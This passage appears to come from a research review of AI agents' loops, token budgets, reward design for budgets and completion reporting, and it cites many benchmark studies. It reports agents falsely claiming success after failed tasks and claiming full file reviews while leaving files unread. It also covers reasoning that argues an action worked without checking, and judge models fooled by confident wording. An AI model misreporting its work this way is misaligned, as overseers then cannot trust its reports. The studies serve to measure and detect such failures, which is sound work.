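Nanda and colleagues report better results. Their system, Wink, sends guidance when a language model detects a loop or another fault. Another language model judged that 94.29% of runs recovered, among those with a single intervention for a reasoning problem, a category that includes loops. But that figure has no comparison group, and counting only runs with one intervention favours those in which the first one worked. In a separate live trial with a control group, agents with Wink had fewer tool failures, used fewer tokens and needed fewer interventions by engineers. Because Wink also corrects agents that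 ignore instructions or misuse tools, the trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from breaking loops.

Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that refuses exact repeats of a call and returns the earlier result. Qwen3-8B completed 25.3% of tasks with the blocker and 25.1% without it, and it tried to repeat calls about as often as before. When asked to reflect when it was stuck, the agent completed 24.3%.

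They then trained the model to prefer the action that had eventually broken each loop. The share of runs with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, and the average run shortened from 15 steps to fewer than 5, but the success rate rose only to 25.9%. Two larger models trained the same way gained about 7 percentage points in success rate. For the smallest model, part of the drop in loops seems to have come from ending runs sooner. At 250 points where a loop had occurred, it submitted a final answer 24.0% of the time after training, up from 3.6%.

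## What does a token budget do to an agent's work?

A token budget limits how much text an agent can read or generate during a run. It controls cost more closely than a step cap does, but it can also affect whether the agent finishes the task, depending partly on where the developer sets it.

An enforced budget is a token limit at which the runtime ends the run. The agent may have no information about it. A stated budget is a figure in the agent's context, for example in the prompt, and does not itself stop the run. With a trained budget, the developer makes the reward in training depend on how many tokens the agent used, so that the finished model adapts its token use. One run can involve all three, and their figures can differ. For example, a prompt may give the agent 115,000 tokens while the runtime allows 230,000.

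### What the budget counts

Input tokens are the text a model reads, and output tokens are the text it generates, including any reasoning it writes before its visible reply. Because the model rereads the history at every call, input grows much faster than output. If the context starts at *L* tokens and grows by *g* tokens per call, *n* calls read a total of

*nL* + *g* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

In the hypothetical twelve-step repair, the model generates 24,000 tokens. If all of them stay in the history, it also rereads a total of 132,000 tokens, not counting the instructions and tool results.

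Rereading earlier text takes little computation because the server usually caches the work it has already done on that text. Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026), in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, recorded token use in 693 runs of engineering agents. Input made up 99.0% of all tokens, but 94.9% of that input came from the cache, so the hardware processed only 6.0% of the total. One successful run read 13.95 million tokens and generated 102,300. It finished under a limit of 230,000 output tokens, but the same limit on input and output together would have stopped it after less than 2% of its total.

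Some budgets weight the types of token instead. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, charge each model call

*c* = *t*(input) + *t*(cached)/10 + 2 × *t*(output),

where *t*(input) counts only uncached text. On that scale the twelve-step repair costs 61,200, if all the rereading comes from the cache. The same run therefore uses 24,000, 156,000 or 61,200 tokens depending on the rule, and a budget figure means little until one knows which rule applies.

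An agent can also exceed an enforced budget. In *GateTruth*, Bhadra (2026) tested agents on repairing and improving chip designs, with limits on tokens, time and tool calls. The runtime checks these limits before each model call and after each tool call but can't interrupt either one, so a long response that begins just under the limit runs to its end. The runtime then stops the agent at the next check and evaluates the design as it stands. If the budget is *B* tokens and the last call uses *C*, the total can reach almost *B* + *C*. If the budget counts input in full, *C* includes the whole history. In the run with 13.95 million input tokens, the largest single context was about 165,000 tokens.

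A developer can limit this overshoot by capping the length of each response, but the cap can also cut off the answer. In a separate part of GateTruth, seven models each wrote 60 chip designs, one response per design. Under a cap of 4,096 output tokens, GPT-5 returned no usable code for 22 designs and passed 28. Under a cap of 16,384, it always returned code, passed 43, and moved from fifth place to first. Claude Opus 4.8, which never reached the smaller cap, passed 42 both times. Bhadra doesn't claim that the cap alone caused the change in ranking, because the two rounds were eight days apart, the providers could have updated the models in between, and he had also changed the program that extracts code from responses.

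### From 115,000 tokens to 230,000

Li and colleagues, in a manuscript dated November 2026, report the sharpest effect of an enforced budget. Their agents worked on power converters, circuits that change one form of electrical supply into another. In the construction tasks, an agent received a written specification and an empty template, and had to build a working model in the simulation program Simulink. A separate script then tested the model at operating points the agent had not seen. The budget counted only output tokens.

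The main model, an open-weight one running on a small local machine, passed 1 of 48 runs with a budget of 115,000 output tokens. In 26 of those runs, the final file was byte-for-byte identical to the empty template because the agent had used its whole budget on reading, reasoning and trying things out before it saved any work. With 230,000 tokens, the same model passed 32 of 62 runs. A larger model running on two machines also did badly with the lower budget, where 10 of its 11 failures ended at the token limit, but it passed 9 of 10 runs with the higher one.

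Doubling the limit made each success much cheaper. If a run succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost of one success is

*c*(pass) + *c*(fail) × (1 − *p*)/*p*,

because each success has to carry the cost of the failures that came before it. At *p* = 1/48, that means 47 failures for each success, most of which used the full allowance. A solved task cost about 5.4 million output tokens under the smaller budget and 0.40 million under the larger one. The saving depends on the higher success rate, so raising the limit on a task that the agent can't do at all would only make each failure more expensive.

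The tasks can be completed within the smaller budget. GPT-6.1 Sol, a commercial cloud model, passed 12 of 12 runs on three construction tasks with the same limit, using between 12% and 49% of it. A run that stops at the cap therefore reflects the particular model and tools used, and Li and colleagues note that the stop doesn't show whether the model or the tools are at fault.

When the limit doubled, the figure in the prompt normally doubled too, so the agent might have done better because it had more tokens or because it was told it had more and planned differently. To separate these explanations, the researchers ran a control batch in which the prompt still stated a limit of 115,000 tokens but the runtime allowed 230,000. All four runs passed, compared with 1 of 8 on the same two tasks when both figures were 115,000. The prompt was the same in both cases, so the improvement must come from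 something other than its wording, probably the higher enforced limit.

The control had only four runs. All four passed, but a standard 95% interval for the true success rate still starts at about 51%. The control also used the larger model, on two machines, rather than the main model, whose success rate rose from 1 in 48 to 32 in 62. It varied the enforced limit while the stated budget stayed fixed, and nobody tested the reverse. The closest comparison is with the larger model's six other runs at 230,000, five of which passed, but those are far too few to show whether the stated budget had its own effect.

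### Cut off at five million

Sonthalia and colleagues gave agents a task that includes managing the budget. An agent receives millions of items, such as product listings, and must answer the same question about each of them. It has ten hours and five million tokens, weighted as above. Asking the language model about every item would far exceed that budget, so the agent has to build a method that uses fewer tokens, perhaps by labelling a sample and training a small model on it. It can check its remaining tokens at any time, and its instructions include a warning that the runtime will stop the run at the limit.

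Ten models attempted three tasks twice each. Of the 60 runs, 21 were stopped when they reached the token limit, and eight of those had not delivered the required file of answers. Four of the eight were by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to monitor the budget. It then launched a script that labelled thousands of samples through the paid interface, and the budget ran out soon afterwards.

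The researchers repeated all 21 of these runs with the budget still stated but no cutoff. Some scores rose a great deal. On a task of deciding whether a person or a language model wrote a text, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, Opus 5's average rose from 0.713 to 0.929 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.500 to 0.800. On a task of judging search results, though, GPT-5.6 Sol still reached only about half the score it gets when it judges each item directly. Of the 60 original runs, 48 had fallen below the range expected from direct answering, and 47 still did with the reruns substituted.

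The cutoff probably lowered scores by less than the improvements suggest. The reruns were fresh attempts, and they were not compared with 21 fresh attempts that kept the cutoff. The original group included runs that had gone badly wrong, and some of those would have scored higher on a second try even with the cutoff.

The other 39 runs ended because the agent submitted its work, and plenty of that work was poor. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened the input file and saw the first 49 lines, along with a warning that the output was incomplete. It concluded that there were only 49 items, answered those, and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left, so a larger budget would not have helped.

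### Telling the agent what is left

Language models do not automatically have a count of the tokens they have used, so an agent told its budget only once, in the prompt, can be close to its limit with nothing in its context to show it. Li and colleagues tested adding a notice of the tokens used and remaining to every tool result. On two construction tasks, 12 of 16 runs passed with the notice and 14 of 24 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer runs stopped at the cap with the notice (2 of 16) than without it (10 of 24). Of the 10 that stopped at the cap without the notice, 4 had already saved a working model to disk, while neither of the 2 with the notice had one. Energy used per solved task was about 40% lower with the notice, although the two sets of runs came from different batches.

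The notice apparently helped the agent stop when it had something to submit, but it didn't clearly help the agent build anything better. That fits an earlier result on search agents from *Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025). According to the summary in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026), a larger allowance of tool calls did not improve results by itself, but telling large models their total and remaining allowance could help them use it when combined with strategies for planning and checking.

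An agent can also stop early because it underestimates how much room it has left. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (Cognition, 2025) describes this problem, which appeared when the company moved its coding agent Devin to a new model. Sonnet 4.5 tracked the space remaining in its context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, but its estimates were precise and consistently too low. When the estimated space was nearly gone, the agent took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even with plenty of room left, which Cognition called "context anxiety". Instructions at the start of the conversation were not enough to prevent it, so the engineers repeated them at the end of the prompt.

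Cognition also found a workaround, which was to switch on a version of the model with a one-million-token window and cap actual use at 200,000. The agent then worked normally. This raised the apparent limit without raising the enforced one, which makes it close to the missing half of Li and colleagues' experiment. But Cognition gave no success rates for the change, and an engineering report on one product is weaker evidence than a controlled trial. The two cases also involve different models. Four runs by an open model passed with a stated budget that was half the real one, while Sonnet 4.5 stopped short because of its own estimate.

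A run that ends this way looks efficient in a log because it finishes under budget, with a final message and no error. A developer who takes low token use as a sign of an easy task would miss the problem.

### Putting the budget into the reward

Lamb and colleagues tested whether training could make an agent fit its work to the budget it is given. They trained two small open models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, mainly on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to carry out requests across simulated phone apps. Each run had a budget of tokens, tool calls or steps, and the agent was shown the total and remaining budget at every step. The researchers trained a separate model for each kind of budget, but each model was trained on budgets of different sizes.

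Showing the agent its budget was not enough to keep it reliably within that budget. Before this training, with a budget of 36 steps, the larger model finished tasks within budget 37% of the time and the smaller model 19%. Under token budgets, the larger model stayed within the limit in fewer than half of its runs. Ordinary training on task success helped somewhat, but how much the agent used then varied little with the budget it was given.

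The researchers then made the reward depend on spending. Let *R* be 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, *C* the amount it spent, and *B* its budget. The simplest of these rewards, called Gate, is

*G* = *R* if *C* ≤ *B*, and *G* = 0 otherwise.

The agent may go over budget during training, but it earns nothing when it does. Gate-Neg gives −1 for any overspend. Dual subtracts two penalties from *R* after an overspend, each at most 0.5. One depends on how often the agent has been exceeding that particular budget, and the other on how far this run went over. A fourth method, Trunc, stops each training run at the limit and rewards whatever the agent has completed by then.

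The last column of the table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between each method's success rate within budget and the best rate any method achieved at the same budget.

| Reward | Success within budget | Failure within budget | Success over budget | Failure over budget | Gap to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 2.92 |
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
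| Gate-Neg | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Trunc | 1 | 0 | Run stopped | Run stopped | 7.56 |

Trunc most resembles how budgets work in practice, but the agent learned less with it than with Gate. Lamb and colleagues suggest that this is because the steps taken after the limit carry information. When a run that goes over budget gets a reward of 0 and another attempt at the same task gets 1, training can push the model away from the actions that led it over budget. If the run stops at the limit, training has no later steps to use.

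The Gate-Neg reward generally kept agents within budget most reliably, but they completed fewer tasks. It scores an unfinished task within budget higher than a finished one that ran over, so an agent near the limit can get a higher reward by giving up. The researchers suggest that the penalty for exceeding the budget may make the model hesitant near the limit.

The trained behaviour carried over to budgets not used in training. On AppWorld, the stronger methods kept most of their advantage at budgets between the training values and outside their range. On a harder set of tasks with unfamiliar apps, the larger model's success continued to rise beyond 29 steps, the largest budget it had trained on. The same models also adapted to step budgets on ASTRA, a separate benchmark of personal-assistant tasks, with no further training. But no method always stayed within budget, so a developer who needs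 a firm limit still has to enforce one.

The agents trained with Gate, Dual and a similar reward adapted partly by batching tool calls. They made about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. Agents trained only on task success made about one call per step whatever the budget.

### Making a model continue

These budgets all limit how many tokens the model can generate, but a budget can also set a minimum, forcing the model to generate more before it may answer.

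*s1: Simple test-time scaling* (January 2025), by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, introduced a technique called budget forcing. Their model wrote out its reasoning, produced a marker to end it, and then gave an answer. To shorten the reasoning, a program inserted the end marker itself. To lengthen it, the program suppressed the marker and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to look again at what it had written. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of two correct answers. The improvement levelled off as the program repeated the intervention, and suppressing the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

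Later work was less encouraging about longer reasoning. In *It's Not That Simple* (2025), Wu found that most of the apparent relation between length and accuracy came from cutting reasoning short, which made answers worse, rather than from extending it. Adding "Wait" gave inconsistent results because the model could switch back and forth between answers. In *Does Thinking More Always Help?* (2025), Ghosal and colleagues found that accuracy rose at first with extra thinking and then fell. For the same number of tokens, several independent attempts at a problem worked better than one long attempt.

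These experiments concern single answers, where the model sees nothing new while it continues. An agent can run a test or open a file, so forcing it to continue might lead to another observation. But Li and colleagues found no consistent benefit from forcing an agent to reason for longer between observations. On one set of six tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 6 of 12 runs at both a low and a high reasoning setting, but used 2.2 times as many output tokens at the high one. Turning reasoning off was no better on construction tasks, where the agent made five times as many tool calls and four of six runs reached the cap. On a controller-tuning task, though, the agent needed about two minutes per success without reasoning, while with reasoning it spent 4.4 hours on eight runs and passed three.

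On another tuning task, feedback mattered much more than effort. The agent passed 3 of 160 runs when it had to submit settings without seeing their effect, and 15 of 16 when it could see a simulated result after each proposal. A minimum token count would have made the submissions longer in the runs without feedback, but the agent still wouldn't have known whether its settings worked.

### Do tokens spent predict success?

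Bhadra reports token use and results for seven models on eight chip-repair tasks. The token figures are medians across tasks, and the costs cover all eight.

| Model | Median tokens | Objectives met, of 8 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25,071 | 5 | $1.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145,978 | 3 | $4.16 |
| GPT-5 | 155,432 | 1 | $3.96 |
| GPT-5-mini | 128,306 | 0 | $0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 200,891 | 0 | $6.59 |
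| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 207,686 | 0 | $2.04 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1,108 | 0 | $0.04 |

The most successful model used fewer tokens than any other except Llama 4 Maverick, which met no objectives and appears to have given up almost immediately. The two models that used the most tokens also met no objectives.

The comparison is small, with one attempt per task. Every model failed the same three objectives, and Bhadra hasn't shown that any design could meet both the target and the equivalence check for them. The comparison also mixes differences between models with differences between runs, so we can't tell from it whether a given model does better when it uses more tokens.

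Within a single model, a larger token allowance raised success in the construction tasks, and Lamb and colleagues' trained agents generally completed more tasks at the budgets where they used more tokens. But among runs with the same allowance, heavy token use is often a sign that the run is going badly. In Li and colleagues' tests, a failed run used between 0.94 and 2.9 times as much energy as a successful one, depending on the task and set-up, and energy use closely follows generation time. One successful construction run stopped after 102,000 output tokens, while a failed run on a harder task in the same batch used all 230,000.

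The same number of tokens can also produce very different work. Sonthalia and colleagues compared their agents with a fixed script that used the same five million tokens to label random samples, then trained two small models on the labels. The better model beat 31 of the 60 agent runs, although nobody had tuned the script to the tasks.

Since no fixed allowance suits every run, a developer might set the limit while the run is in progress. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, built a program that predicts an agent's total consumption and revises the estimate as the run proceeds. After call *k*, the forecast is the amount already spent plus an estimate of the remainder:

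*T*(*k*) = *S*(*k*) + *R*(*k*).

To estimate how many tokens the rest of a run will use, TokenCast divides the run into segments and predicts each segment's number of calls, the text it will add to the history, and its other token use. If an earlier segment adds *g* tokens and *n* calls follow it, those calls process an extra *n* × *g* input tokens in total. A long tool result therefore adds more to the run's token use if it comes early than if it comes near the end.

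On software repairs by GPT-5.4, TokenCast's forecasts before the run started missed by 144,000 tokens on average, barely better than the model's own predictions, which missed by 152,000. Forecasts updated after completed calls missed the remaining consumption by 80,000 tokens on average, compared with 115,000 for the best competing method. Across all the benchmarks and models, TokenCast had no average advantage at the start of a task, but its error was 27.8% lower than the best alternative's once calls had completed. Early evidence from a run appears to predict its token use better than the task description does.

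TokenCast forecasts how many more tokens an agent will use. In a replay of recorded runs, a budget based on these forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed budget while letting the same share of runs reach their end, though a run can reach its end by failing. No agent worked under the new budget, so the replay can't show how one would respond to it. A developer deciding whether to allow another 80,000 tokens would still need some other evidence that the agent is making progress.

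## Can an agent report reliably that it is finished?

A developer can ask the agent how far it has got. Unlike a counter, the agent's report is about the task itself. Most runtimes already act on a crude form of this report when they let the model's output end the run. Testing whether the report is accurate requires a record of the task's true state that doesn't come from the agent.

### Stage tags on a phone repair

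Wang and colleagues took that record from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. In its telecom tasks, the agent resolves a fault on the customer's phone, and a program checks the final state of the phone and account. They left the tasks and tools unchanged and added one instruction, which required the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags: NEEDS_INFO while it is gathering information, READY when it is about to act and nothing has changed yet, POST_OBS when something has changed but work remains, and COMPLETED when no work remains.

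To find the true stage at each message, they replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and read its state before looking at the agent's tag. The state can't show whether an agent still needs information, so they accepted either of the first two tags until the state changed. On twenty tasks, the agent also has to transfer the customer to a human. The first version of the scoring rule left out this requirement, so it counted those tasks as complete from the first message. An audit caught the error.

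Eleven models attempted the full set of tasks. Despite the instruction, four tagged at most 10.1% of their messages, while the other seven tagged at least 93.2%. The table shows the share of correct tags for five of the seven. The last column is based on few messages, from 36 for GPT-4.1 to 135 for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
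| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra exclude the effect of a formatting fault. Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, and the original scoring program could not read the tags inside, so it gave Astra zero at every stage. A runtime with an equally strict parser would also have failed to read Astra's reports, even though they were accurate.

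The older models' mid-task errors mostly understated their progress. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the readable wrong tags indicated a stage that comes before the agent acts, and 10–18% indicated completion too early. The errors also persisted. In 73 of GPT-4.1's 109 runs with at least two mid-task messages, every mid-task tag was wrong. A wrong report doesn't mean the work is going badly, though. GPT-5.5 completed one task after reporting twice, mid-task, that it had not yet changed anything.

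When Astra was wrong after a task was complete, it also reported an earlier stage. It never reported completion after transferring a customer to a human (0 of 18 messages). On the other tasks, it never reported completion before the customer had written something like "it works now" (0 of 42). Some of this caution may be reasonable, because the environment can reach the right state before the agent has any evidence of it. In the invented twelve-step repair, an agent that announced success at step 9, before the test had passed, would be right only by luck. Astra's 48.1% therefore partly reflects what it could observe, although Wang and colleagues did not test the cause.

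### Reports in a scripted history

In a natural conversation, an agent's earlier choices affect when it later reports. Wang and colleagues removed this complication with StageIF, a set of twelve scripted tasks in scheduling and customer support. In one, a user wants to move a meeting and then notify the participants. They wrote the whole history, including the agent's earlier messages, and asked the model for its next response at five points. The model should report the stage at four of these points and call a tool without reporting at the fifth. They fixed the correct answers in advance.

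Seven models gave a correct report in 54.4–97.9% of cases when the task was finished, but in only 0–34.5% when one step was done and another remained. The models usually failed by omitting the report or calling the next tool when they should have reported; wrong tags caused little of the drop. Telling the models the true stage did not generally close the gap, so much of the difficulty was in giving the report rather than working out what it should say.

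Results were much better on a simpler task, in which nine models had to add a marker only to their final reply. They did so correctly 99.0% of the time. That is encouraging for runtimes that need only a signal at the end, but the scripts were short and made completion obvious. Results also may not carry over between settings. Claude Opus 5 reported completion correctly in 98.8% of cases in StageIF but 63.6% in the telecom tasks.

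Wang and colleagues then varied the conditions for continuing while keeping progress the same, with the first step done and the second not. In one version, the agent had the tool for the second step and was responsible for it. In the other, the agent lacked the tool, and a note in the data assigned the step to another system. Across nine models, the share of responses that falsely reported completion rose from 6.2% in the first version to 64.4% in the second. A follow-up varied the two changes separately and found that each increased false reports of completion.

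The instruction defined COMPLETED as the end of the task, but the models may have taken it to mean that they had nothing left to do, which would be a sensible reading. A runtime that relied on the tag would then close the task even if the other system never performed the second step.

When the researchers took 820 replies in which a model had reported completion while work remained, and asked the model directly for the current stage, it answered COMPLETED again every time. Deleting the earlier wrong tag from the history barely changed this result, so the models weren't simply repeating what they had written.

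When the model left out a report, asking it directly produced the right stage in 98.12% of 2,654 requests. However, the right answer was always that the agent needed information, so a model that gave that answer every time would have scored 100%.

### What happens when the report ends the run

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues tested eight models on the scripted tasks under different rules for ending the run. Each row of the table covers 576 runs. A run stalled when control went back to a user who had nothing to add. A few runs ended in other ways, so the rows add up to slightly less than 100%.

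| What ends the run | Task completed | Missing tag ended it | False COMPLETED ended it | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's tag | 40.8% | 22.7% | 1.6% | 33.3% |
| A reply with no tool call | 53.8% | – | – | 45.5% |
| The true state, with a plain reminder | 40.8% | – | – | 59.0% |
| The true state, with a reminder that allows default values | 81.1% | – | – | 18.6% |

When the stopping rule depended on the agent's tag, a missing tag ended a run about fourteen times as often as a false claim of completion. The runtime stopped as soon as a tag was missing, and a more tolerant runtime would have lost fewer runs. The models also had extra reporting instructions under this rule, so the 13-point gap between it and the second row can't be attributed to the stopping rule alone.

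The last two rows differ only in the wording of the message the runtime sends when the agent pauses with work left. Allowing the agent to fill in missing details with default values nearly doubled the completion rate. This 40-point gain is much larger than the difference between the first two rules. A runtime that reads the true state can detect remaining work, but the agent still needs a way to proceed.

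### When a failed run reports success

False completion was rare in those short scripts. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with the state of the environment and found false completion much more common among runs that fail at harder tasks. Some of the runs came from AppWorld, the benchmark of requests across simulated phone apps. An AppWorld agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database when it finishes, so its claim doesn't have to be inferred from its prose.

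Of 1,879 failed runs in which the agent reported a final status, 1,425 (75.8%) reported success. The rate ranged from 67% for LLaMA-3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder. The other two models were GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and all four are old. Advani excluded runs that ended with no status, and also excluded two of the four agent designs because they always wrote "success" when they finished. The 75.8% therefore applies only to failed runs in which the agent could report failure and did report a status.

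A runtime faces the reverse question, because it receives the claim and has to decide whether the run has failed. Let *s* be the share of runs that succeed, *a* the share of failed runs that claim success, and *b* the share of successful runs that claim it. The probability that a claim of success is false is

(1 − *s*)*a* / ((1 − *s*)*a* + *sb*).

In the two AppWorld designs that Advani kept, agents wrote "success" 2,014 times. About 71% of those claims (1,425) were false, largely because the agents failed most of the tasks. If agents were equally likely to claim success after failing but succeeded in 95% of their runs, only about 4% of their claims would be false. The share of false claims can therefore fall sharply as agents get better at the tasks, even if they are no more likely to report a failure when one occurs.

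In Advani's second source, τ²-bench, eight newer models failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs. In 616 of those failures (35.6%), the agent's closing message included a claim to have completed an action that had not succeeded, such as a refund that was missing from the database. If all the successful runs also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of the claims were false. The classification relies on phrases in the closing message. A human check of 200 runs matched the classification in 91.5% of cases, but another 361 failures were too ambiguous to classify.

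The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out long reasoning before it answers, but in these failures the reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked rather than checks of whether it had. False claims appeared in 45% of failures in the airline tasks, 47% in retail and 3% in telecom, where the customer can see whether the phone works. This suggests that having a second party who can check the result reduces false claims, but telecom was the only domain of this kind.

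### Why a second model can be fooled too

Developers often ask another language model to judge whether a run succeeded. Advani tested five judges with several prompts on τ²-bench runs and measured how often a judge gave a false success a higher failure score than a genuine success. The best result was 0.640, where chance would give 0.5. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the expected actions, did not raise any of them above 0.640.

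The judges gave a lot of weight to confident language. Three of them scored runs with words such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs that admitted failure. One judge did best when Advani removed the closing message. When each method could send a tenth of the runs to a human, a small statistical classifier trained on the wording of runs caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half of the classifier's alarms were false.

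Advani also concludes that judges treat long, complex sequences of actions as a sign of success. The evidence comes from AppWorld, where the judges saw only a list of the agent's calls. All 200 runs in that test had failed, though the agent had claimed success in half of them and admitted failure in the other half. A perfect judge would have rated all of them incomplete and scored 0.5, so the judges' best score of 0.537 does not show that they were unable to detect failure.

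The scores well below 0.5 are better evidence of bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 0.274 and 0.368, so it tended to rate runs with false claims as more complete than runs that admitted failure. Length might explain this on the hardest tasks, where runs with false claims averaged 51 calls and honest failures averaged 34. But on the easiest tasks, runs with false claims were shorter, averaging 23 calls against 37, so a preference for length would have favoured the honest failures. Some preference for long runs is plausible, but the test didn't vary length separately from other features of the run.

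### Three errors behind an early finish

An agent can report that it is finished because it has not noticed that work remains, which calls for better checking. It may also suspect that work remains and stop anyway, which calls for better judgement about when to stop. Finally, it may claim something that its own record contradicts, such as having read a file that it never opened. This makes its final message unreliable even when it has the relevant facts.

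Advani's measure counts a false claim of success as a false success whether or not the agent had evidence against it. An agent that promises a refund without calling the refund tool has such evidence, but one that refunds the wrong order may not.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied early stopping on much longer tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*. Seventeen models attempted 46 jobs in a computer terminal, such as reproducing an experiment or repairing a data pipeline, usually with a limit of 90 minutes. A program scored the parts of each job and combined the scores into a reward between 0 and 1, with 0.95 counting as a pass. In 124 runs that did not pass, the agent ended the run itself before the time was up. The researchers call 14 of these "false finishes" because the agent had earned a reward of at least 0.75.

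The agents could not see most of the checks, which used harder inputs than the public examples, with renamed fields, missing values or added noise. An agent that stopped at a reward of 0.92 might have had no sign of a fault, or it might have thought of another test and decided not to run it, and the reward would be the same either way. Seven of the 14 false finishes came from different models on a single task, all stopping between 0.80 and 0.87 with about 20 minutes left. Because their scores were so close, the models most likely all missed the same requirement.

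In the other 110 early exits, the agent had scored less than 0.75. Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.11 when it stopped, and Kimi K2.7 Code averaged 0.51. Some of these agents may have thought they were done and others may have given up, but the benchmark doesn't record which.

Early exits accounted for only 19% of the 660 failures in the paper's breakdown, while running out of time accounted for 78% (518 failures). These shares are approximate, because 17 models each attempting 46 tasks, with 50 passes in total, should leave 732 failures, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

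### Claims checked against the agent's own record

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to distinguishing the three errors. The researchers asked agents to review every file in a collection and to state how they had scoped the review. The five scenarios were a sprint-planning brief, a set of mathematical proofs, a security audit, an infrastructure review and a decision on whether to release a payments service. Every collection fitted in every model's context window, so no agent had to skip files for lack of room.

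A program searched each run's tool results to find which files had reached the agent. It counted a file as touched if the results contained at least one line that appeared in no other file. A language model then compared the agent's final report with the list of untouched files. This was an easier task than the one given to Advani's judge, because the model didn't have to determine whether the agent had done the work.

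Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%) across twelve models. The table shows what the agents reported in those incomplete runs.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
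| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| All twelve models | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

Agents made an explicit false claim in 52.8% of the incomplete runs. Counting silent omissions as well, Smyth and colleagues classify 80.4% of the reports as misleading. The models differed greatly within that combined figure. Grok rarely made an explicit false claim but often failed to mention the unfinished work, while Opus 5 either admitted it or denied it.

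An agent that admitted leaving files unread knew about the gap and stopped anyway, so any error was one of judgement. An agent that claimed a full review contradicted the record of its own tool calls, but this doesn't prove that it knew the claim was false, since it may have lost track of which files it had opened. Silence is harder to interpret, because the agent may have missed the gap or chosen not to mention it. Smyth and colleagues deliberately make no inference about intent.

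Delegation also complicates the comparison. Claude Sonnet 5 handed work to subagents in 61 of its 100 runs, and the researchers merged the subagents' records with the main agent's. In those runs, the main agent may have passed on a subagent's false account without having any evidence against it. But delegation can't explain all the misleading reports, because almost all incomplete reviews by the three GPT models were still misleading in a separate experiment that prohibited subagents. When subagents were required, agents completed more reviews, but at least 83% of the incomplete ones were misleading for every model tested.

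Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted that their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew that someone still had to check the remaining files.

These rates don't describe ordinary use. The researchers made the collections large and scattered the evidence across files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. But the criterion is lenient, because an agent that read one line of each file and claimed to have read everything would not count as overclaiming, and 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read fewer than half the lines.

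### Asking for confidence instead

A plain claim of completion doesn't show how sure the agent is. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models state their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step while they searched the web for answers to hard questions. Confidence at the last step separated successful runs from failed ones fairly well. When a successful run was compared with a failed one, the successful run had the higher confidence about 85% of the time on average, with a range of 74% to 92% across models and sets of questions.

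Halfway through a run, the same comparison was right only about 60% of the time, and measures based on the probabilities of the model's words did no better. The researchers attribute this mainly to changes of direction. On one set of questions, the agent abandoned its line of search at least once in 86.8% of runs, so its confidence before that point was about a line it did not finish. From the early part of a run to the last step, confidence rose by an average of 15 points in successful runs and fell by an average of 6 in failed ones.

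This test differs from the stage tags because the agent had to predict whether its answer would be right rather than report what it had already done. It also measures only how well confidence ranks the runs. A developer would still need runs with known outcomes, for each model and kind of task, to find out whether a confidence of 80 means the answer is probably right.

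## Can steps, calls and tokens add up without useful work?

An agent can use many steps, calls and tokens without getting closer to a result, even if it has no incentive to look busy. Rewards in training can encourage padding, but nobody has shown such an incentive in the runs covered by the studies below.

### What can be deleted from a run

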